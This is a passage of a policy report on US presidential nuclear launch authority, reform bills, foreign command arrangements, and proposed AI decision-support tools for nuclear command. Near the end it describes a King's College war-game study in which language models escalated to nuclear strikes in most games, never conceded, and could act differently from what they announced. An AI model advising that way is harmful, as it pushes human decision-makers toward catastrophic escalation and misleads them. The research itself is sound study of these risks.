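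Defenders of the president's constitutional power cite the role of commander in chief, while reformers cite Congress's power to declare war. Neither clause mentions nuclear weapons, and Wellerstein considers both too vague to settle the matter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 let the president transfer weapons to the military but set out no procedure for using them. The office of Rep. Scott Peters, who sponsors the certification bill, argues that the Constitution's silence leaves room for Congress to take part in the decision. Blair thought it debatable whether Congress could rewrite the chain of command, but noted that Congress could withhold money for new nuclear weapons until the executive branch changed the procedure itself. A spending ban like the one in the Senate bill also rests on Congress's power over money, but a court might find that it interferes too much with the president's command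 of a war.

Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that President Trump has many of the psychological traits that could lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons, and that the war with Iran has made the danger more urgent. Trump, however, said of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 2025 that "we just can't ever use them". The case for requiring a second person's consent doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because a sane president can also be wrong. A second person is most useful if they are willing to disagree and have an independent source of information.

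Adding people to the decision can also be dangerous. Small groups can talk themselves into a shared mistake, and in large groups everyone may assume that someone else is responsible. Members of Congress have often been more eager for war than the president, so requiring the president to ask them might not produce restraint.

### What refusing an order could achieve

Without a law requiring a second person's consent, the remaining check is officers' duty to refuse an illegal order. Senators examined this duty in November 2017, after Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". Betts and Waxman (2018) describe how General Kehler, the retired STRATCOM commander, tried to calm fears that a president might start a nuclear war on a whim. He pointed to the duty to refuse but couldn't say what would happen after a refusal. The same month, General John Hyten, then the head of STRATCOM, said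 he too would resist an illegal order. Kos and Gibbons recount that he expected senior officers to respond to such an order by offering the president legal ways to reach the same goal.

Blair was not reassured, because the generals had spoken only of illegal orders, and a terrible order can be legal. Military lawyers had already approved the existing plans, which by his estimate contained more than 1,500 aim points, many hundreds of them inside cities. An officer would find it hard to declare a strike unlawful if it came from those plans. A stronger objection would be that no attack was under way or imminent, so the United States had no right to strike in self-defense. But Blair thought the generals would defer to the president on whether a threat was imminent. Refusal is therefore more likely to stop an order given outside any crisis than one given in a real crisis that the president has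 misjudged.

An objection has to come before the order goes out, and a STRATCOM commander who objected would need the officers at the Pentagon's command center to withhold the order too. Submarines could add another delay. According to Blair, they would surface to confirm a launch order that arrived without any earlier increase in readiness. This check would expose a forged order but not an unwise one that came from the president.

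A refusal could probably only delay a launch. In that time the president might calm down, or advisers might reach the vice president, who can take over under the 25th Amendment if a majority of the cabinet declares in writing that the president is unable to serve. Blair thought the 25th Amendment process was too slow for a launch procedure that takes minutes, but a refusal that lasted an hour might make it possible. The president might also fire the general who refused and give the order to the next one. During the Watergate scandal, Schlesinger and Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from Nixon. Blair thought this may have been prudent at the time but was legally dubious and set a bad precedent.

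The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) warns that once the president has ordered a nuclear strike, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop it. *The President (Probably) Isn't Going To Nuke Anything This Week* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, rejects the idea that presidents may use nuclear weapons however they like. These claims are compatible because the first is right about legal orders, however unwise, and the second about illegal ones. Officers would have to tell the two kinds of order apart in minutes.

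Wellerstein asks those who trust the military to stop a bad order why they don't make the veto official. If it stays informal, neither the officers nor the president knows in advance what will happen. But an official military veto would weaken civilian control, which is a reason to give the second vote to another civilian. A clear law would also make it easier for officers to refuse. No court could rule on a first strike before launch, but officers asked to carry out a strike that Congress had expressly forbidden would not need to debate proportionality. The bills might therefore work more through their effect on officers than through their effect on the president.

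### Shared authority in other countries

The Union of Concerned Scientists considers some other countries' arrangements distinctly less risky than the American one. In 2019, Wellerstein compared what was publicly known about these arrangements and expressed many doubts about how they would work in practice.

| Country | Believed arrangement | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| India | The prime minister decides, as head of the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority | Whether other members could block an order |
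| Pakistan | The prime minister has headed the National Command Authority since 2010, when the role passed from the president | How orders pass to the military, and whether anyone has a veto |
| Russia | The president, defense minister and chief of the General Staff have satchels, and at least two must authorize a strike | Whether the president must be one of the two |
| China | The heads of two committees must give the order | One person headed both |
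| France | The president holds half of the codes, and the head of the president's military staff holds the rest | Whether that officer could start an order as well as confirm one |
| Israel | The prime minister and defense minister must agree | How firm the evidence is |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister decides alone | How an order would work in practice, since officers are meant to have no discretion |

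In both India and Pakistan, the formal power to order nuclear use seems to belong to the prime minister, although a council or authority is involved in the decision. Such a body can advise a leader without being able to stop one, so its title is weak evidence that anyone else must consent. In Pakistan, a civilian heads the authority, but it is unclear from the rules how much influence the army would have in a crisis.

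In China, one person held both offices, so the requirement for a second person's consent was only a formality. Israel seems to have anticipated this problem, because another minister takes the second role when the prime minister is also the defense minister, as has often happened. An American law that relied on the defense secretary would need a similar rule for when the post is empty or held by an acting secretary.

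If any two of the three Russian officials can authorize a strike, the president can't act alone, but the other two might be able to act without the president. That would protect against a reckless leader but create another route to a launch. If the president must be one of the two, the system would be much closer to what American reformers want. Wellerstein could not establish which rule Russia follows, and he found no authoritative account of North Korea's procedures.

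### Bills and policy in 2025 and 2026

In a poll cited by Knight-Boyle, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and Kos and Gibbons cite a 2023 poll in which majorities wanted military leaders and Congress to have a greater role. Congress has done little to change this arrangement. Senator Edward Markey and six colleagues introduced the declaration-of-war bill in January 2025, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House. WTFVote's page on the House version, *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, listed no action after the bill's referral to committee as of May 2026. The certification bill, which Peters introduced in May 2025, was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

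The dispute over silo missiles has produced a more modest proposal. An amendment from Representative Jerrold Nadler, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), would have the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine compare land-based missiles with a force of submarines and bombers. The Academies would also assess the risk of accidents and miscalculation, and the effects of de-alerting or retiring the current missiles. Their assessment would be a useful successor to the IDA study, which did not set out to review the whole nuclear force.

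The executive branch has kept both sole authority and the option to launch under attack. In 2022 the Biden administration confirmed that presidents need not rely on that option, because enough forces would survive an attack. The clearest recent change is in the range of options a president has. In testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that the department was "increasing options available to the President" for deterring or responding to a nuclear contingency. More options could help a president avoid an excessive strike, but they would not give the president more time or require a second person's consent.

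The war with Iran has tested how well Congress can restrain a president who has already decided to fight. Trump ordered the attack in February 2026 without congressional approval (Mascaro, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*, 2026), and many Democrats called it illegal. Peters used the war to argue for the certification bill in *Nuclear war shouldn’t come down to just one person* (2026). By November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Kyrylenko's *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (2026).

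In June both houses of Congress voted to order US troops out of the war, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. The resolution lacked the force of law, and the fighting went on (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026, *Hold Fast*). In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) accuse Trump of defying Congress and call for firmer action. Congress took almost four months to pass even this resolution, which is far too long for any nuclear crisis.

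The Markey bill would make a nuclear first strike illegal unless Congress had voted for it. In the Iran war, by contrast, the president could continue fighting as long as Congress did not stop him. Overriding a veto of the bill would take two-thirds of both houses, and the June resolution fell well short of that, passing the House by seven votes and the Senate by two.

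## What automated tools could do for the president and advisers

In the invented crisis with Country X, the president asked whether the nuclear-armed aircraft were still at their bases, and nobody on the call knew. A program that searched new satellite images might have found the aircraft before the briefing began. Such programs are called decision support tools, which gather, display or analyze information for the people deciding but don't make the decision. The US military has had these tools for decades, including the 1970s program that estimated deaths from blast and fallout, and it now wants to add AI to them.

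### How different kinds of software fail

Missile warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and work out the missile's path, then pass the result to people to check. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify. With fixed rules, the same input always produces the same output, so engineers can usually trace a mistake to a bad rule or to bad data, which caused the false alarms of June 1980.

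Statistical machine learning starts from examples instead. Engineers might feed a program thousands of satellite recordings of rockets, fires and sunlit clouds, and the program would adjust itself until it could tell them apart. It would then give each new recording a score, such as a 93% chance of a rocket. This approach can find patterns that nobody could write down as a rule. But it can be badly wrong about something unlike its examples, and it may still give a high score when it is.

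Large language models learn from huge amounts of text and write their answers in ordinary language. An adviser could ask one to summarize forty intelligence reports and then ask follow-up questions. The model's mistakes are easy to miss because a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. A summary might leave out the word "possibly", or turn two reports of the same explosion into two explosions.

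A single tool could combine all these methods. Machine learning might classify a heat source, a fixed rule might determine whom to alert, and a language model might write the summary. If the classification was wrong, the summary would still present it to the president clearly and confidently.

### Seven tasks

Officials and analysts have discussed tools for at least seven tasks. In the table, "planned" means the military has funded or begun developing a tool, and "proposed" means only that someone has suggested it.

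| Task | Input | Output | Who sees it | What a mistake could do | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine sensor data | Satellite and radar tracks | One picture of objects and their paths | Warning officers, then the commanders who brief the president | Start a conference over nothing, or delay a necessary one | Deployed; how much machine learning feeds a missile attack conference is unknown |
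| Summarize intelligence | Images, intercepts, agency reports | A short text, or an alert that something has changed | Analysts, then advisers | Turn a guess into a fact that everyone on the call repeats | Proposed; use in a conference unknown |
| Display the situation | Warnings, state of the forces, options | A shared screen | Senior commanders and the people above them | Give everyone the same outdated picture | Planned |
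| Estimate strike effects | Targets, weapons, weather, population | Damage and casualty figures | Planners, then the president in summary | Make a strike look more effective or less deadly than it is | Deployed; use of AI unknown |
| Generate or rank options | Goals, limits, available forces | Draft plans, perhaps with a preferred one | Planners, then the STRATCOM commander | Leave out the best choice, or hide a political judgment in a score | Planning software deployed; use of AI for nuclear options unknown |
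| Predict an adversary's reply | Doctrine, past behavior, current intelligence | Likely reactions, perhaps with probabilities | Advisers | Make a strike look safe, or waiting look dangerous | Proposed |
| Keep communications open | Condition of each link, priority of each message | A route for the call or order | Technicians; everyone else notices only whether the call works | Cut off an adviser or delay an order | AI proposed; current use unknown |

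A mistake in the first two tasks affects all the later ones, because displays, casualty estimates and lists of options depend on accurate information about the threat. Shanahan therefore has good reason to worry most about AI in intelligence.

### Finding missiles and aircraft

NORAD's Pathfinder system combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to sit in separate systems, and Mishra and Reiner report that operators can now assess threats faster. It is unclear from public accounts whether Pathfinder's combined data reaches a missile attack conference.

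The military wants to combine more kinds of data. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2020), a budget document for Congress, includes about $7 million for missile warning system work that would harmonize the displays for long-range missile warning, regional missile warning and missile defense, and add data from "non-traditional" sources. In his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Admiral Correll, who has since become STRATCOM commander, supported using such sources. He thought they would make warnings more accurate and give commanders fuller information for advising national leaders.

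Combining data should catch signals that a single sensor would miss, but it can remove a useful check. In June 1980 the command posts' screens showed different things, which helped officers doubt the alarm. A single combined picture would have shown everyone the same false missiles. Warning officers should therefore keep direct access to sensor data, which officers used in November 1979 to establish that a reported attack was false.

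The search for Country X's aircraft shows both the value and the danger of machine learning. Suppose the aircraft are at one of 200 airfields. An image-recognition tool has a 90% chance of flagging the right airfield, and a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average it will flag about four wrong airfields:

- Expected wrong flags = 199 × 0.02 ≈ 4
- Share of flags that are right = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4) ≈ 18%

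An automated tool that narrowed a search for aircraft from 200 airfields to about five would greatly help an analyst, who could then check those few. But an adviser who heard only that the tool had found the aircraft "with 90% accuracy" might recommend a strike on an empty airfield.

Summaries of intelligence have a similar problem. At a 2025 symposium, Air Force and Space Force officers discussed using AI to help staff with intelligence processing, maintenance and logistics, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*. Suppose one agency reports that Country X is moving warheads, and two others repeat the claim. A language model might write that three agencies have confirmed the movement. Linking each sentence of the summary to the original report would let an analyst find the error, but probably not in the few minutes before a president has to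 decide. During a missile attack, it would be safer to read out the handful of reports that matter.

### A display for the conference

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review promised new technology for displaying and analyzing information to support presidential decisions. By February 2019 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military panel that approves requirements for new equipment, had endorsed the need for such a tool. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) calls the tool the Decision Support System, or DSS. It would collect strategic information on a common visual display that leaders could use while traveling.

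The intended users were regional and other senior commanders "and above". These very probably included the president, because the document lists the White House Military Office among the project's supporters, though it doesn't name the president. The U.S. Air Force planned to spend $13.35 million over three years, starting in fiscal 2020, and scheduled eight software deliveries. Several earlier attempts at a similar tool had failed, which the Air Force blamed on a lack of "community buy-in" and the absence of a proper purchasing process, not on the technology.

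DSS was also supposed to show response options alongside the threat. It has since become part of a larger program, the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System (SMPES). HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a commercial database's summary of the fiscal 2026 budget request, describes a "Conference Module" for nuclear command and control that was still in development. The request included $75.2 million for the whole program, which combines six older projects. Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System* also called SMPES a future system. The public record doesn't show whether a president has ever used any part of it.

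None of the tools described here requires advanced AI. A well-designed screen with fixed rules could list who is on the call and show when someone drops off. It could also show the time of every report and mark options that will expire soon. Carter would have found even the list of names useful in the 1977 exercise.

A display could also make the conference worse. If it showed three strike options in large boxes and "wait" in small type or not at all, it would repeat the bias that critics see in the black book. An old map might look current because the clock beside it was still running. The screen might also freeze, so participants would need to be able to continue by voice.

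### Estimating damage and writing options

STRATCOM's planners already use software called the Mission Planning and Analysis System to develop nuclear and conventional attack options, according to HigherGov. SMPES is supposed to add better information about the consequences of a strike. Other software in the program tracks how ready missiles, aircraft and submarines are and how well they might survive an attack.

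Faster calculations would be valuable during a crisis that lasts days. A planner could replace the average winds in an old casualty estimate with tonight's forecast, or check within minutes whether moving an aim point would spare a town. But speed would not correct a wrong assumption. If a program leaves out deaths from fire, as the 1977 briefing papers did, a faster version will still underestimate the death toll. Machine learning could add another error if engineers trained a quick program to imitate a slower physics model and planners then used it for a city or weapon unlike any in the training examples.

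The military wanted faster planning long before the current interest in AI. The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) cites "shortened timelines for senior leader decision-making" as a reason to modernize STRATCOM's planning software, which was to support both advance and adaptive planning. Such software could reject a plan that needed an unavailable bomber or would cause more civilian deaths than the president allowed. A language model could draft many more options, but planners would still have to check each one against the targets, the forces and the law, and checking fifty drafts might take all night.

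Ranking the options is riskier than drafting them, because a ranking needs a number for how much each outcome matters. In the Country X example, a conventional attack had a 70% chance of closing the remote airfield and a small nuclear weapon had a 95% chance. Suppose analysts also guess that the conventional attack has a 5% chance of causing a wider war and the nuclear attack a 10% chance. A simple formula might be:

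- Score = chance of closing the airfield − *k* × chance of a wider war

Here *k* is how many times worse a wider war would be than leaving the airfield open. The nuclear attack ranks first if *k* is 4, by 0.55 to 0.50, but the order changes at 5, and at 6 the conventional attack ranks first, by 0.40 to 0.35. Most people would surely choose a much higher value for *k*, but the president might never learn that someone had chosen one. Any tool that ranks options should show the president the value of *k*, or leave the ranking to people.

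Even the 5% and 10% are guesses about how Country X would react. A program that produced them from thousands of simulated crises might make them look like measurements.

Language models could still help staff study escalation in peacetime. Planners could ask a model to argue from the position of Country X's leaders and explain why they might see a small strike on one airfield as the start of an invasion. The staff could then check the argument with regional specialists and rewrite any plan that sent the wrong signal. The model would be useful here if it suggested reactions the staff had overlooked, even if its predictions were wrong. It would be much harder to justify asking the same model during the conference how likely those reactions were.

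### Keeping people on the line

The Congressional Research Service notes that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems must work during and after an attack, including for the decision conference and for sending orders to the forces. Software could then look for a working route for messages faster than a person could. Saltini and colleagues see an important role for AI here, because people can't manage the flow of messages "at machine speeds".

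Managing the conference's communication links seems one of the better uses for automation, since a technician can test whether a message arrived. Deciding who gets the remaining capacity when links fail is harder. If one good link is left, a rule might give it to the president and the STRATCOM commander and drop the defense secretary. That could be right for sending an order but wrong for discussing one. Officials should set such priorities beforehand, and the software should alert everyone on the call that the secretary has been disconnected.

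### What STRATCOM has said about AI

General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until December 2025, argued for AI in nuclear command and control at a 2024 conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He pointed to growing threats, cybersecurity concerns and more sensor data than people could handle, and said advanced systems could inform commanders faster. He also said the military must never let AI make the decisions.

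STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, its annual report to Congress, was the first to have a section on NC3 and AI. Mishra and Reiner quote its promise to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". STRATCOM also promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from launching weapons to at least some of the information a president receives. The quoted passage does not define "critical", so a program that removes duplicate reports might not count, even though it could discard an important report. The officers at the 2025 symposium were less strict. According to TWZ, they wanted people in "or at least on" the loop. A person on the loop only steps in to stop a system that otherwise acts by itself.

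The statement also suggests that much of the work was still undone in early 2025. STRATCOM still needed data scientists with AI expertise, and wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward using AI in nuclear systems. According to the news site Breaking Defense, Cotton said the command had "a long way to go" in centralizing its data and that incompatible formats were holding it back.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* reports that when Correll took over STRATCOM in December 2025, he spoke of turning a "data advantage" into a "decision advantage" and then a "warfighting advantage". He used almost the same words in an interview six months later. Readers could easily take that interview as evidence that AI was already writing nuclear options, especially given the headline of DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans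 'faster and sooner' with AI* (2026).

But the remark about options came from General Randall Reed, the head of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment. Sitting beside Correll, Reed said that with AI "we can generate options for him faster and sooner". He meant options for transport and supply, which could help Correll develop his own plans sooner. Reed's other example was predicting how weather and sea conditions would affect a route. The interview is therefore evidence that the military uses AI for logistics, including logistics that support STRATCOM, but not that AI generates nuclear strike options. Correll told DefenseScoop that AI let STRATCOM staff "accelerate decision loops", but that the command would be "very deliberate" about technology for its nuclear forces and would keep a human in the loop.

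By August 2026 Correll was also warning that AI and social media could corrupt the information commanders receive. He argued that controlling information might become as important as controlling territory, according to Breaking Defense's *'No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,' STRATCOM chief says* (2026). In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he called for protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions. False information is a problem for any tool that collects open or commercial data. If a fake video of a missile launch fools three news sites, software that counts them as separate sources will treat the launch as well confirmed.

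Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the military has already begun to integrate advanced AI into NC3, but their evidence is indirect. OpenAI agreed to let researchers at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories test its models, and Anthropic worked with the government to examine how language models might increase or reduce nuclear risks. The laboratories design and maintain warheads but do not run the decision conference. The military may well be using more AI than it has announced, but these partnerships don't show that it is.

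### Old computers and missing examples

The technical objections to AI are much stronger for some tasks than for others. Satellites have recorded many rocket launches, so engineers have plenty of examples for teaching a program to recognize one, but they have no recording of a nuclear missile attack on the United States. They have even less evidence for predicting how leaders of one nuclear power would respond to a nuclear strike by another, because this has never happened.

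Simulations can fill some of the gap, but they reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. A program might detect every attack in a thousand simulations because all of them began with a large launch from known missile fields, while a real attack might start with damaged satellites and two cruise missiles. According to TWZ, one officer told the 2025 symposium that AI is "only as good as the data that is fed into it".

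Rare errors are also hard to measure. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, engineers can use a standard statistical rule to conclude with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that a warning program gives fewer than one false alarm in a million checks, they would need about three million independent tests without a false alarm. Routine sensor data might provide that many tests in calm periods, but not during a nuclear crisis, when the forces on both sides would behave unusually.

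An adviser who doubts a machine-learning result may also struggle to question it. A human analyst who reports a 93% chance of attack can explain which radar track was convincing and what would change the estimate. Any explanation a program produces might not match how it reached its estimate, so the adviser would have to compare the result with other evidence. This takes time, and people under pressure may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

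The age of NC3 makes AI harder to add. Saltini and colleagues describe most of the US system as a Cold War relic, and argue that China can adopt modern technology more quickly because its system is simpler. They see the current modernization as an opportunity to add AI throughout. In 2019, the US Air Force described nuclear planning and command software that had grown out of several single-purpose systems over 30 years. Engineers who connect a new tool to software like this have to translate between formats, and each translation could introduce an error, such as changing a zero to a two. Many of the systems also serve conventional operations, so a change made for nuclear operations can affect conventional ones, and vice versa.

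Failing computers are still worth replacing, and new fixed-rule software with better tests would probably be safer than the old software. The case for AI is also fairly strong where a person can check the result before anyone relies on it, as with the five flagged airfields.

### What to do with two saved minutes

Supporters of AI often say it will give leaders more time. In Blair's reconstruction of a missile attack with a 30-minute flight time, detecting the launch and making a first assessment take four minutes. The table assumes a new tool cuts this to two minutes, keeps Blair's estimates for every other step, and compares three ways to use the two minutes saved.

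| | No tool | Longer discussion | Earlier decision | Longer check by warning officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment ends | Minute 4 | Minute 2 | Minute 2 | Minute 4 |
| President has heard the briefing | Minute 10 | Minute 8 | Minute 8 | Minute 10 |
| Discussion ends | Minute 17 | Minute 17 | Minute 15 | Minute 17 |
| **Length of discussion** | **7 minutes** | **9 minutes** | **7 minutes** | **7 minutes** |
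| Discussion time after minute 15, when Blair expects the radar checks to be complete | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | None | 2 minutes |
| Last land-based missiles leave | Minute 27 | Minute 27 | Minute 25 | Minute 27 |

The longer discussion would give the president two more minutes for questions. If eleven advisers each spoke for 30 seconds, three and a half minutes would remain instead of one and a half. The president could ask what the United States would lose by waiting and still have time to hear the answer.

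With the earlier decision, the president would still have seven minutes, but software can't make the attacking missiles reach the radars' field of view any sooner. The president would therefore have to choose at about the moment the last radar reports arrived, with no time to discuss them. For a launch under attack only, getting missiles out of their silos two minutes earlier would give some protection if warheads arrived ahead of the estimate or the order took longer than expected to reach the crews.

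The warning officers could also keep the time the tool saves. In Blair's timeline, they have about three minutes between the first satellite data and their report. If the tool assembled the data in one minute, they could spend the other two looking for a fault or calling another command post. Requiring them to report at minute two instead would shorten the main human check before anyone calls the president. For a confusing signal, extra checking seems the better use of the time, because if officers catch a false alarm in minute four, the president never has to decide how to respond to it.

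With a 15-minute missile flight, it is easier to choose between discussing longer and sending the order earlier. The two extra minutes would give the president four minutes for discussion instead of two. Sending the order two minutes earlier would hardly help the land-based missiles, which would still be in their silos when the first warheads exploded.

Official language leaves room for both uses. The Air Force's 2020 budget document refers to leaders' "decision space" for a nuclear response, which suggests more time to think. STRATCOM's posture statement and Correll's interview refer to accelerating decisions. A faster assessment need not mean a faster choice, but officers who have trained to save seconds may make the president feel rushed too. A written rule could prevent this by setting the deadline according to the expected time of impact rather than a fixed time after the call starts.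 The STRATCOM commander would then tell the president, "This option expires at minute 17," whether the briefing ended at minute eight or minute ten.

In a regional war, faster planning may help little if planning did not cause the delay. In the Country X example, the news that the aircraft had moved arrived during the fourteen-hour wait for new options. If AI had written those options in two hours, the president might have received a plan to bomb three empty bases before learning that the aircraft had left.

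## Experiments on how people and AI models decide in nuclear crises

A president could still make a terrible decision after getting a fast and accurate summary from an AI tool. Researchers cannot run experiments on a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they have put volunteers into imagined crises and AI models into simulated ones. The volunteer studies test how people cope with time pressure, casualty figures and machine advice, and the model studies test what advice a machine might give.

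### Volunteers in the president's place

The closest imitation of the decision conference is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. The participant plays the president. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes the scenario, in which warning systems report nuclear missiles heading for the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

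Between September and December 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. They wanted to know which strikes people consider valid and what information and advice they rely on. They interviewed the participants afterwards and published the transcripts in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025). A summary from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes one experiment and two controlled observations. It concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally with missiles on the way.

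That conclusion is plausible, but the simulation is weak evidence of how likely a president would be to launch. People who volunteer to play the president during a nuclear attack may expect to order a strike, because that seems to be the point of the simulation. Participants also had about twice as long to deliberate as the seven minutes a president would have in Blair's timeline. The transcripts are probably more useful for learning what people ask about, and forget to ask about, when they first see such a menu.

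### When people trust a machine

Automation bias could affect a president who never looks at a computer, because the advisers on the call might be relying on one. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for this bias by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with help from either a person or an AI.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent. If the same pattern holds for senior officials, a short introduction to AI might make them worse at judging its advice.

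But these were ordinary adults, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. Horowitz and Kahn also point to research suggesting that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. A president might therefore make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning because it came from a machine.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, studied incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defenses. They found that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Case studies of accidents can't show how often this happens, because they leave out the times an operator rightly overruled the machine. The nuclear record includes both kinds of behavior. In June 1980, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines because of numbers on a screen, while in 1983 Petrov rejected his computer's warning.

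### Casualty figures and the menu

Good information doesn't help much if people can't grasp what the numbers mean. Psychologists use the term "psychic numbing" to describe how people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths may hardly feel worse than a hundred thousand.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) looked for this effect in a survey of 2,957 American adults. They read an article about an invented ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner and, in most versions, save all the American troops who would otherwise die. One group could choose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the other a strike that would kill 2 million. Depending on the version, the number of troops at risk ranged from 100 to 40,000 or was not given.

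On average, 31.6% chose the smaller strike and 27.6% chose the larger one, a small difference given that the larger strike would kill twenty times as many people. The scenario, in which 20,000 troops are at risk, comes from a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. In that survey, about 56% approved of the smaller strike and 48% approved of the larger, according to Scientific American.

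These averages are weaker evidence of numbing than they seem, because someone who rejects every nuclear strike on principle gives the same answer whatever the death toll, as does someone who would accept any strike that saves American soldiers. The averages also hide a real difference between the 50% who chose the smaller strike with 40,000 troops at risk and the 35.9% who chose the larger one, which shows that some people clearly did weigh the numbers.

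The more important result for the decision conference came later in the survey, when the researchers offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war.

| Strike offered at first | Chose it at first | Then chose the smaller strike | Then chose the larger strike | Then chose either strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

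Adding a larger strike to the options hardly changed total support for nuclear use, but adding a smaller one raised it by 12 percentage points. Of the people who had first preferred to continue the ground war, 169 switched to the smaller strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain".

This is rare direct evidence on the old dispute about menus, and it supports both sides. Critics feared that smaller options would make presidents more willing to use nuclear weapons, and the volunteers did become more willing. But most of those who had chosen to kill 2 million people also moved to the smaller strike. If each volunteer's choice had decided one war, the average number of Iranian deaths would have fallen from about 552,000 to 137,000. Neither the scenario nor this calculation includes retaliation or any later wars that the first nuclear strike made more likely.

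### The King's College war games

Someone deciding whether to use nuclear weapons might also ask a language model for advice. The best-known test of how such models behave in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. Many people learned of it through the claim that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. The players led two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

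The 95% means that at least one side reached level 450 on Payne's scale in 20 of the 21 games. He labels this category "tactical use", but it also includes two kinds of threat.

| Level | Action | Does a nuclear weapon explode? | Counted in the 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Nuclear test or remote explosion as a demonstration | Yes, but not on a target | No |
| 350 | Threat against the opponent's forces | No | No |
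| 450 | Limited strike on a military target | Yes | Yes |
| 575 | Strike on a military base in the opponent's homeland | Yes | Yes |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes | Yes | Yes |
| 850 | Threat against major cities | No | Yes |
| 950 | Preparation for a strategic strike, as a final warning | No | Yes |
| 1000 | Attack on the capital and population centers | Yes | Yes |

Payne mentions three occasions when a side seems to have made one of the higher threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A strike may have followed in those games, so the number of games with a real strike could be 20 or a little lower. Payne also reports that both sides at least signaled that they might use nuclear weapons in 95% of games, a figure that is easy to confuse with the headline one.

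Even so, nuclear use was common. The next table shows how often each model reached each level in the 14 times it played a side, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Level 450 or higher | Level 850 or higher | Level 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game outright. Civilian deaths didn't affect the score. A concession would usually have meant losing territory, which may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, a result Payne finds alarming. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive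 and that hesitation meant "total annihilation".

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in one of its six turns as a leader without a deadline and in all eight with one. This would be worrying in a tool for a conference held under time pressure. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some about national survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

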